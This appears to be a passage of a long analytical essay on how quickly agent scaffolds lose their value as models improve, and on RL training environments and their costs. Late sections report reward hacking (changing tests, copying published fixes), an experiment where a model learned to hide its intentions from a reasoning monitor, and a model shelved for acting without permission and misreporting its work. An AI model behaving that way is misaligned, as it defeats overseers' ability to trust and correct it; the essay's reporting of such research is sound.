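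Claude 4 Sonnet still scored 5.47 points higher with OpenHands than without it. The shelf life therefore estimates when an old system becomes replaceable, which can happen long before scaffolds stop helping. The benefit also faded faster for some scaffolds than for others. OpenHands removed 29% of the older model's failures and 16% of the newer model's, while Tools removed 22% and 21%. These figures come from leaderboard entries, not a controlled experiment, so the scaffolds may have changed between the two models.

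### OpenAI's audit of the benchmark

Both Sonnets are now well over a year old, and SWE-bench Verified is no longer a good measure of the best models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of them had serious flaws.

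In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accept only one implementation. One test imports a function, `get_annotation`, that isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features missing from the description. The flawed tasks make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, so a model that solved every sound task and nothing else would score about 84%.

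Some of the answers had also leaked to the models. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled which version of the web framework Django had introduced a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't explicitly ask for.

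Faulty tests shrink r in the same proportion as g, so they leave the shelf-life estimate unchanged, except when scores are near the highest achievable. In the six months before the audit, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, or one point a month. At that rate a 13.6-point lead would last more than a year, but only because better models had so little room to score higher.

Leaked answers are a bigger problem, because newer models may have been trained on more of them, which would make r too high and T too short. OpenAI didn't test either Sonnet for this, so nobody knows how much of the 12-point rise between them came from memorized answers.

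OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the best models improved much faster. OpenAI later reported that the best models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, about 7 points a month. At that rate, models would take 11 to 26 days to gain the 2.67 to 6 points that OpenCode added for the Qwen models. This estimate is very rough because the Qwen models ran with thinking mode off and the 57-point rise may not have been measured with a minimal scaffold.

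Anyone calculating r also has to check that the scores came from the same scaffold. Epoch AI, for example, significantly upgraded its own scaffold in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. A jump in its scores at that point could come from better models, the new scaffold or both.

### Nine days in the lead on ARC-AGI-2

In 2026 an elaborate scaffold lost its lead even faster on a harder benchmark, ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes the scaffold, which Land built alone over several months in autumn 2025.

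It collects up to 29 attempts at each puzzle from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some attempts start from the grids as text, some start from an image of them, and some produce a program that transforms them. Three separate calls to GPT-5.2 then read all the attempts, including their reasoning, and choose two answers, the number the benchmark allows.

Land submitted the system on 15 December 2025. On 3 February 2026, ARC Prize announced that the system had solved 72.9% of the puzzles at $38.99 each. GPT-5.2 Pro, the best single model on the leaderboard, had solved 54.2%. Nine days later, Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reported a score of 84.6%, which ARC Prize had verified. The system's advantage lasted 59 days counting from Land's submission, which is a fairer starting point than the announcement because the system used the models available in December.

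But Deep Think is also more than a bare model, because it uses far more computation on each question. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) compares an earlier version with the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro on one puzzle from the older ARC-AGI-1 set. The ordinary model solved it with 96 reasoning tokens, while Deep Think used 138,000. Land's table of competitors lists that earlier Deep Think at $77.16 a puzzle, about twice the cost of his own system.

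Chollet and colleagues think long reasoning of this kind works much like a scaffold that repeatedly proposes and checks answers. They expected AI companies to build general improvements from scaffolds into the services they sell. On this reading, Land's hand-built search lost to a search that Google runs on its own servers.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is a cleaner example of a model overtaking a scaffold. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, quotes ARC Prize's result for the model, 77% at $0.96 a puzzle. The model scored four points higher than Land's system at about a fortieth of the cost.

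Something similar had happened to Poetiq, a company whose scaffold raised Gemini 3 Pro from 31% at $0.81 a puzzle to 54% at $31, according to Chollet and colleagues. In December 2025 the best single model that ARC Prize had verified was Opus 4.5, at 37.6%. GPT-5.2 came out that month and reached 52.9% for $1.90 a puzzle at its highest reasoning setting, almost matching Poetiq's scaffold at a sixteenth of the cost.

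Neither case is a simple example of built-in human knowledge losing to computation. Land's scaffold contains almost no advice about puzzles. He tried prompts that prescribed stages of reasoning or suggested looking for symmetry and rotation, and found that the system did worse on the hardest puzzles as the prompts became more detailed. He thinks the models spent their effort on following instructions. He didn't run controlled comparisons of these prompts because one full run of the system costs about $2,400.

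The remaining scaffold was mostly search, one of Sutton's two general methods, but it still lost its lead within two months. A scaffold that improves with computation can still lose its advantage quickly if the next model achieves more with the same computation.

Land expects his design to score higher with stronger models, but to lead the best of them by less. The room for a lead has narrowed. In autumn 2026 the ARC Prize results page listed several models above 90% on ARC-AGI-2, so a scaffold could add less than ten points to any of them.

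### When a three-month gain pays

A scaffold that is useful only briefly is still worth building if the extra tasks it solves in that time are worth more than the cost of building, maintaining and removing it.

If new models arrive steadily, the lead shrinks in a straight line to zero. The total gain is then g × T / 2, half of what a constant lead would bring. Building time reduces the gain because it shortens the scaffold's useful life and uses up the months when the lead would be largest. If building takes b months, the total gain is (g − rb)² / 2r, in points times months.

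Suppose an agent handles 2,000 bug reports a month and each extra fix is worth $50. One percentage point is 20 fixes, or $1,000 a month. An engineer costs $15,000 a month, upkeep costs $1,000 a month while the scaffold is in use, and removing it costs $2,000. Fees for the model are the same with or without the scaffold. With the OpenHands figures for g and r, the sums are:

| Time to build | Building | Upkeep and removal | Value of extra fixes | Result |
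|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | $3,750 | $4,950 | $18,500 | +$9,800 |
| One month | $15,000 | $4,200 | $10,300 | −$8,900 |
| Two months | $30,000 | $3,200 | $3,100 | −$30,100 |

A team that adopts an existing open-source scaffold instead of writing its own could realistically finish in a week. The one-month project would break even at about 3,700 reports a month. At 20,000 reports, it would bring in $103,000 at the same cost of $19,200. A three-month gain therefore justifies the project for a large company but not for a small one doing the same work.

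The team also has to guess r before it starts. If models improved at half the assumed rate, the one-month project would earn about $31,000 and cost $22,400, so it would be profitable after all. At twice the assumed rate, it would earn about $1,500.

The table understates the value of a scaffold that also helps the next model. Between the two Sonnet releases, a team that finished a scaffold as good as OpenHands after one month would have had the full 13.60-point gain for the remaining 1.86 months. That gain would have been worth about $25,300, enough by itself to cover building and upkeep. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the same scaffold would still have brought in about $5,500 a month for $1,000 in upkeep, so removing it on release day would have been a mistake.

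Some scaffolds carry over to other models. Poetiq reported similar gains when it put its scaffold around Opus 4.5, though at about $60 a puzzle. On ProgramBench, OpenCode reliably helped only the strongest models. Anthropic's context resets, however, were useless one model later.

The assumption of equal model fees is far from true for scaffolds that make many attempts. Poetiq's scaffold solved 23 more puzzles per hundred for about $3,000 more, or roughly $130 for each extra solution. Land's scaffold solved 20 more per hundred than GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, at about $185 for each extra solution, although failed calls to OpenAI's service inflated his costs. If an extra solution is worth less than that to a company, the scaffold loses money on every run, and a longer-lasting advantage adds to the loss.

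Waiting for a better model makes the most sense when the work isn't urgent. For example, a company with a backlog of 2,000 old bug reports could have used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the OpenHands scaffold in early 2025 and, at the benchmark's rates, fixed about 1,330 of them. If it had waited 87 days and used Claude 4 Sonnet in a minimal scaffold, it would have fixed about 1,300. OpenHands' main benefit would have been about 270 fixes arriving three months earlier.

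## Which parts of an agent the argument applies to

A shelf-life calculation treats a scaffold as one block with a single gain, but its parts don't all age in the same way. Three questions help to tell them apart:

1. Does the part tell the model how to solve the task?
2. Does it give the model access or information that it could not otherwise have?
3. Does it produce better results when it has more computation to use?

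Sutton's argument applies most strongly against parts that only tell the model how to work, such as a rule that it must plan before it opens any file. It applies less strongly against the command line, which shows the model which tests fail. Running a job five times and keeping a version that passes the tests involves no advice about programming, and this method improves with every extra run.

Raykar sorts designs in a similar way. He puts prescribed workflows, stages and specialised tools on one side, and feedback loops, searches that the agent runs itself and code execution on the other. The three questions separate the reasons behind such a list, and they sort the main parts of an agent like this:

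| Part | Tells the model how? | Gives access or information? | Improves with computation? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert personas, prescribed steps | Yes | No | No | Condemned |
| Fixed retrieval sequence | Yes | Some | No | Condemned |
| Search tools and indexes | No | Yes | Yes | Spared |
| Assigned roles | Yes | No | No | Condemned |
| Memory and context compression | Partly | Yes | Partly | Disputed |
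| General tools, sandboxes | No | Yes | Yes | Spared |
| Repeated attempts with tests or a proof checker | No | Yes | Yes | Spared |
| A model that reviews the work | Partly | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Permissions, logs, audit | No | No | No | Outside the test |

"Condemned" means that a part's benefit should fade as models improve, without specifying how soon. A condemned part can still be worth building in the meantime.

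### Personas and prescribed steps

Many early prompts told the model what kind of expert to be. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* describes a test of this practice from Wharton's Prompting Science series. The researchers gave six models nearly 200 PhD-level questions from one test and 300 similarly hard ones from another. Expert personas did not consistently improve accuracy, even when the persona matched the subject. A toddler persona lowered accuracy in four of the six models. Some models given the wrong profession declined to answer because the assigned role lacked the expertise, sometimes in more than 10 of 25 attempts.

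Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, said personas matter less today than people assumed when language models first came out. The result is consistent with that, but a test of six models at one time can't show that the effect of personas has declined, since they may never have helped much on questions of fact.

Ethan Mollick, another member of the team, writes in his newsletter One Useful Thing that newer models plan the steps themselves and that his group's research finds prescribed planning steps have "much less value". Believers in the bitter lesson expect this trend, but a one-line summary is weak evidence for it.

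An earlier report in the series, *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), found that small changes in the prompt or the scoring could dramatically change the same model's results, which is a reason for caution about all such tests. The Wharton tests also use exam questions, whereas an agent acts many times and sees the results. A bad instruction might do more damage to an agent's work, or the agent might use the feedback to correct the error.

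Product teams have been cutting prompts. Raykar reports that OpenAI cut the Codex CLI instructions from about 300 lines to about 100 when it released GPT-5 Codex, a model made for coding agents.

### Retrieval against agents that search for themselves

The early coding assistants that Raykar describes used a retrieval pipeline to choose which chunks of a project to paste into the prompt. A typical pipeline uses a small neural network to turn each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picks the few chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's. In agent-led search, the language model does the searching itself and can search again after reading the results.

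Du, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A-RAG*, compared the two approaches using an older and a newer model. Their agent has a plain loop and three tools: keyword search, embedding search, and a tool that opens a full chunk. They tested it against seven pipelines that either search once or follow fixed steps. The table shows the agent's lead, in percentage points, over the best pipeline for each set of questions.

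| Questions | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | +5.5 | +11.7 |
| HotpotQA | −3.6 | +8.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | −4.5 | +2.5 |
| Medical | +4.1 | +5.8 |
| Novels | +2.6 | +8.2 |

The agent's lead is larger with GPT-5-mini than with the older GPT-4o-mini on every set. With GPT-4o-mini, the best pipeline still won on two sets, so choosing a pipeline was reasonable at the time. On the medical questions, GPT-5-mini scored 90.5% with no documents and at most 87.3% with a pipeline, which suggests that the pasted text lowered its accuracy.

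With agent-led search, the stronger model also gained more from extra computation. Raising the limit from 5 to 20 steps improved GPT-5-mini's accuracy on MuSiQue by about 8% and GPT-4o-mini's by about 4%. A pipeline that searches only once cannot use the extra steps. But Du and colleagues compared only two models, and they built the winning system. GPT-5-mini also judged the answers, including its own.

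The same experiments count against the fixed sequence but support keeping the index as one tool among several. Without the embedding search, the agent lost 4.7 points on MuSiQue, though a point or less elsewhere. With only the embedding search, it scored 66.2% on MuSiQue instead of 74.1% and read ten times as much text.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, went further and removed the index. They compared two agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp in which agents search a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents instead of the web. Both agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and could search repeatedly. One could only send queries to an embedding search, while the other searched the raw files with command-line tools such as `grep`, which finds exact text. The command-line agent answered 80.0% of 830 questions correctly and cost $1,016, while the embedding-search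 agent answered 69.0% correctly and cost $1,440.

The command-line agent got more out of the documents it found, because it could look for an exact name inside a document and start the next search from what it read. Finding more documents was not the main reason it won. On 142 of the 176 questions that only the command-line agent got right, the other agent had found at least one of the documents it needed.

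The command-line agent ran in Claude Code and the other in the benchmark's own program, so part of the gain may come from Claude Code. A second test partly avoids this problem. With the small model GPT-5.4 nano and a minimal scaffold built on Pi, an agent that could only read files and run `grep` answered 61 of 100 questions correctly at about 3.6 cents each. The agent with embedding search answered 45 correctly at about 5 cents each.

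But the advantage depended on the size of the collection. When Li and colleagues doubled it to 200,000 documents, the Claude Code agent needed 87 tool calls per question instead of 39, and its accuracy fell by 13.6 points. At 400,000 documents, it got 37.5% right and ran out of calls on 20 of the 100 questions. Indexing processes every document in advance, and a capable model can do without it only while the collection is small enough to search directly.

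Other comparisons vary, but few make a strong case for the fixed pipeline:

- Sen, Kasturi and Lumer (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, found that `grep` generally beat embedding search on 116 questions about past conversations. Scores also depended strongly on which scaffold they used.
- Subramanian, Akinfaderin and colleagues (2026), in *Keyword search is all you need*, report that an agent with keyword search reached over 90% of a pipeline's performance without a database of embeddings. That is a small loss in exchange for a simpler system.
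- *CodeGrep* (2026) trained a search agent with RL to find the relevant code for a coding task. It retrieved well on 43.0% of tasks, against 7.0% for both keyword ranking and embeddings.

Code also suits agent-led search because an index of a project goes out of date with every edit. Claude Code reads the current files instead, as the survey *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) points out.

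### Roles and organisation

A rule that makes one agent the architect and another the tester sets how the models divide the work. Such rules once had a clear purpose. In *Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams* (2024), agents without an organisation sent redundant messages and interrupted one another, and a designated leader made them more efficient. But Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* that the advantage of several agents over one shrank as models improved.

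Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, varied how much freedom a team has. In one arrangement, a coordinator gives every agent its role. In another, the agents work in a fixed order, and each reads the finished work of those before it, then chooses its own role or stands aside. In a third, all agents choose at the same time and know only which roles they played on earlier tasks.

The middle arrangement, the fixed order, did best. With 16 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 on complex tasks, it scored 0.875 on a quality scale from 0.25 to 1, and the coordinator's team scored 0.767. The differences were similar with two other models. In a smaller trial with GPT-4.1-mini, the fixed order scored 0.724, the coordinator 0.640 and full freedom 0.503. Full freedom did worst because agents that couldn't see each other's current work duplicated it.

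The fixed order lets later agents see what earlier ones have done, which may be why it was worth keeping when the assigned roles were not. Whether self-chosen roles did better also depended on the model. In a separate comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better when it chose freely (0.594 against 0.574), while the weaker GLM-5 did better with fixed roles (0.574 against 0.519). Dochkina made up the tasks and a language model scored the results, so differences this small are weak evidence.

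The most striking example of a large team with little imposed structure came in September 2026, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. A group of about 10,000 OpenAI agents found a proof that it can. They all ran an unreleased model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and they finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

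OpenAI's staff made several decisions along the way:

- They gave separate groups different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof that flows stay smooth and some for a disproof.
- Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution.
- They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on. The winning group received such guidance.
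- They switched the agents to a further trained version of the model partway through.

OpenAI describes no assigned roles or chain of command within the groups. While working on Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 48,000 tokens per message. Most of the output was therefore probably work rather than conversation. Mollick calls the coordination "remarkably thin", and the run helped change his mind about how much design a team of agents needs.

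The run is an example, not a controlled test. Nobody gave the same model a hand-designed organisation or tried 100 agents on Navier–Stokes for longer, so the run can't show that loose organisation beats a designed one or that the problem needed 10,000 agents. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), and few teams could afford the same approach.

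A system with thin coordination can still rely on human knowledge. Scientific American reports that two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, originally developed the approach that the agents used. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents. A proof also suits a large group of agents unusually well, since thousands of them can pursue separate ideas and a program can check the result. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) notes that teams tend to help on work that divides into parallel pieces and can do worse than one agent when each step depends on the last.

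### Memory and context management

Whether the argument applies to memory is disputed. Storing an agent's history outside the text it can read gives it access to information it would otherwise lose, but deciding what to delete or summarise requires guessing what it will need.

Li and colleagues tested this guess with GPT-5.4 nano on 100 questions. With no management, the agent got 72 right. Cutting each tool result off at 50,000 characters gave 75, and a stricter cap of 20,000 gave 69. Adding a rule that clears old results raised the score to 77, and adding summaries on top of that gave 73. These five scores are nearly indistinguishable, because if two versions disagree on 20 questions, chance alone would typically move the difference between their scores by four or five. The results are therefore weak evidence for Li and colleagues' view that the 77 marks a sweet spot.

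Earlier results on hand-built memory are mixed. Compression lowered scores on ProgramBench, while keeping the conversation and the model's reasoning raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points. Both results would make sense if hand-built memory helps when it preserves what the model has seen and can hurt when it discards some of it.

Even relevant experience can hurt an agent's performance. Rodionov let agents play seven tutorial mazes before a harder one. With GPT-5.5, the tutorials lowered scores at both reasoning settings he tried. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they helped at one setting and had small, mixed effects at a higher one. Better models may therefore benefit more from the same memory, as Anthropic found with compression on BrowseComp. If so, the case for supplying memory could grow even as the case for hand-written rules about it weakens.

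### Tools and sandboxes

Tools that let the model act or observe are the clearest example of parts that a better model doesn't replace, though their design is more likely to change. Anthropic removed a tool for making several edits at once from Claude Code, and Cloudflare now turns specialised tools into programming interfaces because models are better at writing code than at making long series of tool calls. The planning tools that Vercel deleted contained a method rather than a way to act or observe.

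General tools also let a model spend more computation. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 nano scored 61 out of 100 with only `grep` and file reading, and 73 with a full command line. The full command line also nearly doubled the number of tool calls and almost tripled the cost.

A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can run code without affecting anything outside it. OpenAI's mathematical agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, while the company kept them isolated and monitored. A stronger model benefits from having a place to run code, but it still needs to be isolated.

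### Verifiers and repeated attempts

If a model solves a task with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 20% and ten attempts, that is 89%. But the scaffold has to pick a correct attempt, and if it picks at random, it is still right only 20% of the time.

A verifier is whatever does the picking, such as a set of tests. Suppose it accepts every correct attempt and also, by mistake, 10% of the wrong ones. Then the share of accepted attempts that are correct is:

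0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 71%

Ten attempts give a correct final answer about 69% of the time. A thousand would raise this only to its limit of 71%, because extra attempts help only when the verifier accepts none of the first ten, which happens occasionally. Halving the verifier's error rate would raise the limit to 83%. Repeated sampling therefore fits Sutton's lesson only to the extent that the verifier is accurate, and people often have to write the verifier.

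Mathematics has an excellent verifier. After the Navier–Stokes agents had their proof, GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. People built Lean, but it contains no advice on fluids and can check as many proofs as computing power allows. Running a program's tests is similar, since the result is a fact about the program that the model can't establish for certain by reasoning alone.

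There is a weaker case for keeping a second model that reads the work and gives an opinion. Its only advantage over the first model is a fresh view, and it is needed because the first model misses its own mistakes. Rajasekaran's evaluator became unnecessary on jobs that Opus 4.6 did well alone.

Even a spared method can lose its lead, as Land's system of repeated attempts did to Deep Think.

### Permissions, logs and audit

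Permission checks do badly on all three questions. They contain no method, they take access away, and more computation doesn't improve them. That isn't a reason to remove them, because, like the approval steps on Komesarook's list, they exist so that somebody answers for what the agent does. Thoughtworks describes scaffolds that work but that nobody could explain to an auditor, and says few organisations have a named person accountable for theirs. For scaffolds that rewrite themselves, it recommends recording every change so that people can review and reverse it, and letting software propose changes but having a person approve them.

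A more capable model can increase this need. Mollick writes that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because in testing it acted without permission and misreported what it had done. A log kept by the scaffold doesn't depend on the model's honesty. Companies may still ask for fewer approvals as models become more reliable, but that is a decision about how much risk to accept, which E − M doesn't measure.

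### Where the questions give no clear answer

Some instructions both tell the model how to work and make it use more computation, such as Xu and colleagues' prompt to keep optimising and Rodionov's instruction to stop and report difficulties. In tests outside ARC-AGI-3, Rodionov's instruction raised scores in seven of eight comparisons on mazes but made only small, mixed differences on command-line tasks. Training may make the wording of such prompts obsolete while the extra computation remains useful.

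Whether the argument applies can also depend on how finely a team divides a part. A single instruction file might contain both the name of the test command, which the model may have no other way of learning, and an instruction to run the tests after every edit, which it can learn in training. The team would have to sort the file line by line, as Anthropic did when it cut Claude Code's prompt.

Whether part of an agent gives the model something it could not otherwise have can also change over time. If Sutton and Javed get their continually learning systems to work, some stored notes will no longer meet this test, even if nobody edits the code.

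## Training environments and rewards as hand-engineering

When a newer model in a minimal scaffold matches an older model in an elaborate one, people may have trained the newer model to do what the old scaffold did. Much of this training is now RL on tasks that people build for that purpose. A serious objection to applying the bitter lesson to agents is therefore that hand-engineering has only moved from the scaffold into training.

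### How people build an environment

An RL environment is a simulated place for a model to work, along with the actions the model can take there. Each task adds an instruction and a grader, which is the program, checklist or second model that turns an attempt into a score. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment suppliers for an Epoch AI newsletter, give the example of a copy of Excel in which the model must summarise revenue by region in a pivot table. Building it takes roughly six steps:

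1. Engineers write a working copy of the spreadsheet program.
2. They prepare the starting state, a file of raw sales data.
3. A task writer, often an expert in the field, writes the instruction and a correct solution.
4. An engineer writes a grader that compares the model's table with that solution.
5. Testers look for ways to get the reward without doing the work, and close them.
6. The team runs a model on the task many times to see whether it is too easy or too hard.

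Some office work has no single correct answer. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes how a supplier might train a model to make good slides by building a copy of PowerPoint and hiring management consultants and designers to write a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring each attempt.

Coding tasks need less invention because software projects keep their history. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes SWE-rebench, a pipeline that turns past bug fixes into tasks. Each task starts from the project as it was just before the fix and is graded with the tests that came with the fix. A task is valid only if at least one test fails before the fix, every failing test passes after it, and nothing that worked before breaks.

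Difficulty matters because, as in the AutoScaffold experiments, a model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts succeed or all fail. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If no attempt succeeds, the task may be impossible, so a supplier may ask a second person to solve it without seeing the answer.

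### One attempt, from action to weights

In the pivot-table task, the model first outputs a request to open the sales file, and the environment returns its contents. The model then sends requests to insert the table, put regions in the rows, add up the revenue and save the file. The grader gives a reward of 1 if the table matches the reference solution and 0 if it doesn't.

One reward means little until the training program compares it with others. *From Reasoning to Agentic Thinking*, a technical blog post, explains how a widely used algorithm, GRPO, does this. It runs the same task many times (64 in DeepSeek's published settings) and gives each attempt an advantage:

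advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 16 of the 64 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The program then adjusts the weights to make the text of the successful attempts more likely and the text of the failures less likely, while limiting how much one update can change the model. If only two attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about +5.6, so a success affects the update more when successes are rare.

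A reward given only at the end of a task doesn't identify which actions earned it. When an agent succeeds after 50 steps, the training algorithm reinforces the useful and pointless steps alike, and it can separate them only by comparing many attempts. Designers can reward intermediate steps, but then they are prescribing part of the method.

Scaffolds are also part of training. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* defines an environment as the task, the rubric and the harness through which the model acts. It cites the coding company Cursor, which trained its Composer model for its own editor. A model that seems to need little help in a scaffold may have been trained on thousands of attempts in it.

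### Prices and people

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One unusually complex software task | up to $20,000, but rarely |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Computation for training on one task | about $2,400 |

The first four prices come from Barber and Denain, who also heard that buyers pay four to five times as much for exclusive use. The last is an estimate by Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They assume that each task is used five times, and that each use takes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens, which costs $480 per use. Their company, Mechanize, sells tasks, so it gains if laboratories think cheap ones waste compute. They used a retail price for tokens, which may be well above what a laboratory pays to produce them.

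OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies to develop its ChatGPT Agent, according to Kourabi and Patel. At $20,000 each, 300 copies would cost $6 million. By comparison, Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, so most environment spending probably goes to tasks, graders and more complicated simulations.

Rubrics take a lot of expert time. In The Verge's 2025 feature *Feeding the machine*, people who write them said that spending ten hours or more on one is not unusual. Others in the industry said that laboratories order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run. At ten hours each, 100,000 rubrics would take a million hours, or a year of full-time work for about 500 people.

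Suppliers have grown quickly on this demand. Scale AI told Kantrowitz (2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*) that RL had grown from under a quarter to over half of its training work in six months. Snorkel AI's annualised revenue rose from about $20 million to over $350 million in a year, according to Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*. Mercor, which connects laboratories with experts, was paying its contractors more than $4 million a day by July 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. These companies also sell evaluations and older kinds of training data, so their revenue overstates the market for environments.

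OpenAI still spends far more on computation than on human experts and training environments. ForkLog reports that the company planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025. Barber and Denain project that its research computing will cost $19 billion in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure, so the planned $1 billion was about a tenth of research computing costs in 2025. Zhu and Kang argue the opposite in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. The two views may be compatible, because a research budget pays for many experiments and a single training run uses only part of it.

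### The case that the work has only moved

People choose the tasks that a model practises, and therefore which of its abilities improve. They also write the graders, so the model learns to satisfy their idea of good work. Suppose an accountant knows that a report should give a source for every figure. An engineer could put this rule in an agent's prompt, or a laboratory could put it in a rubric and deduct points when the model ignores it. Both methods use the accountant's knowledge to give the model the same habit.

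Laboratories appear to add abilities one area at a time. Scale AI's Chetan Rane told Kantrowitz that models were diverging because some laboratories were concentrating on code and others on business or consumer tasks. ChinaTalk explains that when a model suddenly starts to work well in Slack or Google Docs, its developer has trained it in those programs. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist, told The Verge that if the laboratories' hopes for general models were right, the need for human data would fall as performance rose, but spending was going up instead.

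Like scaffolds, environments go out of date. ChinaTalk reports that they lose value as models improve, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees would discard a task once the model solved it about 70% of the time. The simulated software lasts longer. Kourabi and Patel say that laboratories reuse copies of websites to train later models.

But the word "only" in the objection is too strong, because one environment can replace the work of many teams. Suppose 1,000 companies each pay an engineer $15,000 to build a scaffold for the same program, for a total of $15 million. A laboratory could build a detailed copy of that program for $300,000 and 500 tasks at $2,000 each, for a total of $1.3 million. If training on them made the scaffolds unnecessary, people would do much less work in total, even though the laboratory did more.

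### Setting the goal and leaving the method open

Proponents of the bitter lesson can reply that a planner specifies how the model should work, while an environment specifies only the goal. For example, the tests for a bug fix don't specify how to find the bug. Similarly, people invented the rules of chess, but AlphaZero still developed its own strategies.

The best evidence for this reply is DeepSeek-R1, one of the first reasoning models. Epoch AI explained in 2025 that the model's developers rewarded correct answers and gave no credit for sensible intermediate steps. The model still learned to write long chains of reasoning, and its answers improved as the chains got longer. People had supplied the problems and the answers, but not this method of solving them.

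The reply is much weaker for rubrics. *Feeding the machine* describes a rubric from an OpenAI medical benchmark, for a question about an unresponsive neighbour. A response earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria. The rubric is close to a written procedure, and a model that learns to satisfy it has learned the procedure. Joelle Pineau of the AI company Cohere doubts that a single reward can capture work in which several values conflict.

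Even in coding, a grader that doesn't prescribe a method may miss part of what makes the work good. Many solutions can pass the same tests, and one researcher told Barber and Denain that some involve better engineering decisions than others. Rewarding those decisions would require a rubric or a model that judges the design. Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards, which measure consequences in the world, would in principle avoid the need for either, but most of the environments on sale are simulations where a table or a slide deck has no consequences.

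### Reward hacking

Leaving the method open also allows reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the grader's designers intended. In a bug-repair task, a model might search the web for the published fix, read later versions of the project that already contain it, or change the tests instead of the code.

More computation makes such discoveries more likely. If one attempt in a thousand finds a loophole, the chance that at least one does is about 6% in 64 attempts but over 99% in 6,400. The algorithm rewards that attempt like a real success, and if real successes are rare, it pushes the model strongly toward the loophole. A grader that was good enough for a small training run may therefore fail in a large one, so somebody has to improve it as computation grows.

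Monitoring a model's reasoning does not fully solve the problem of cheating. *From Reasoning to Agentic Thinking* describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues on OpenAI's o3-mini, in which a weaker model monitored the agent's reasoning and was at first good at catching cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, the agent learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

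Barber and Denain's interviewees still named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, although models had become better behaved over the previous year. One founder said that checking for reward hacking takes "many many iterations". Each fix is hand-written knowledge about the flaws of one simulation, so it may be of little use elsewhere. Graders can also reject correct solutions, as the tests for some SWE-bench Verified tasks did.

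### Whether the lessons carry over

A habit trained into a model's weights is present in every product that uses the model, unlike a rule in a scaffold, which helps only the product that contains it. When a laboratory trains a new base model, it has to teach the habit again, but it can do so mostly with computation because it already owns the environments. Kourabi and Patel add that laboratories keep the records of earlier runs and use them in later training.

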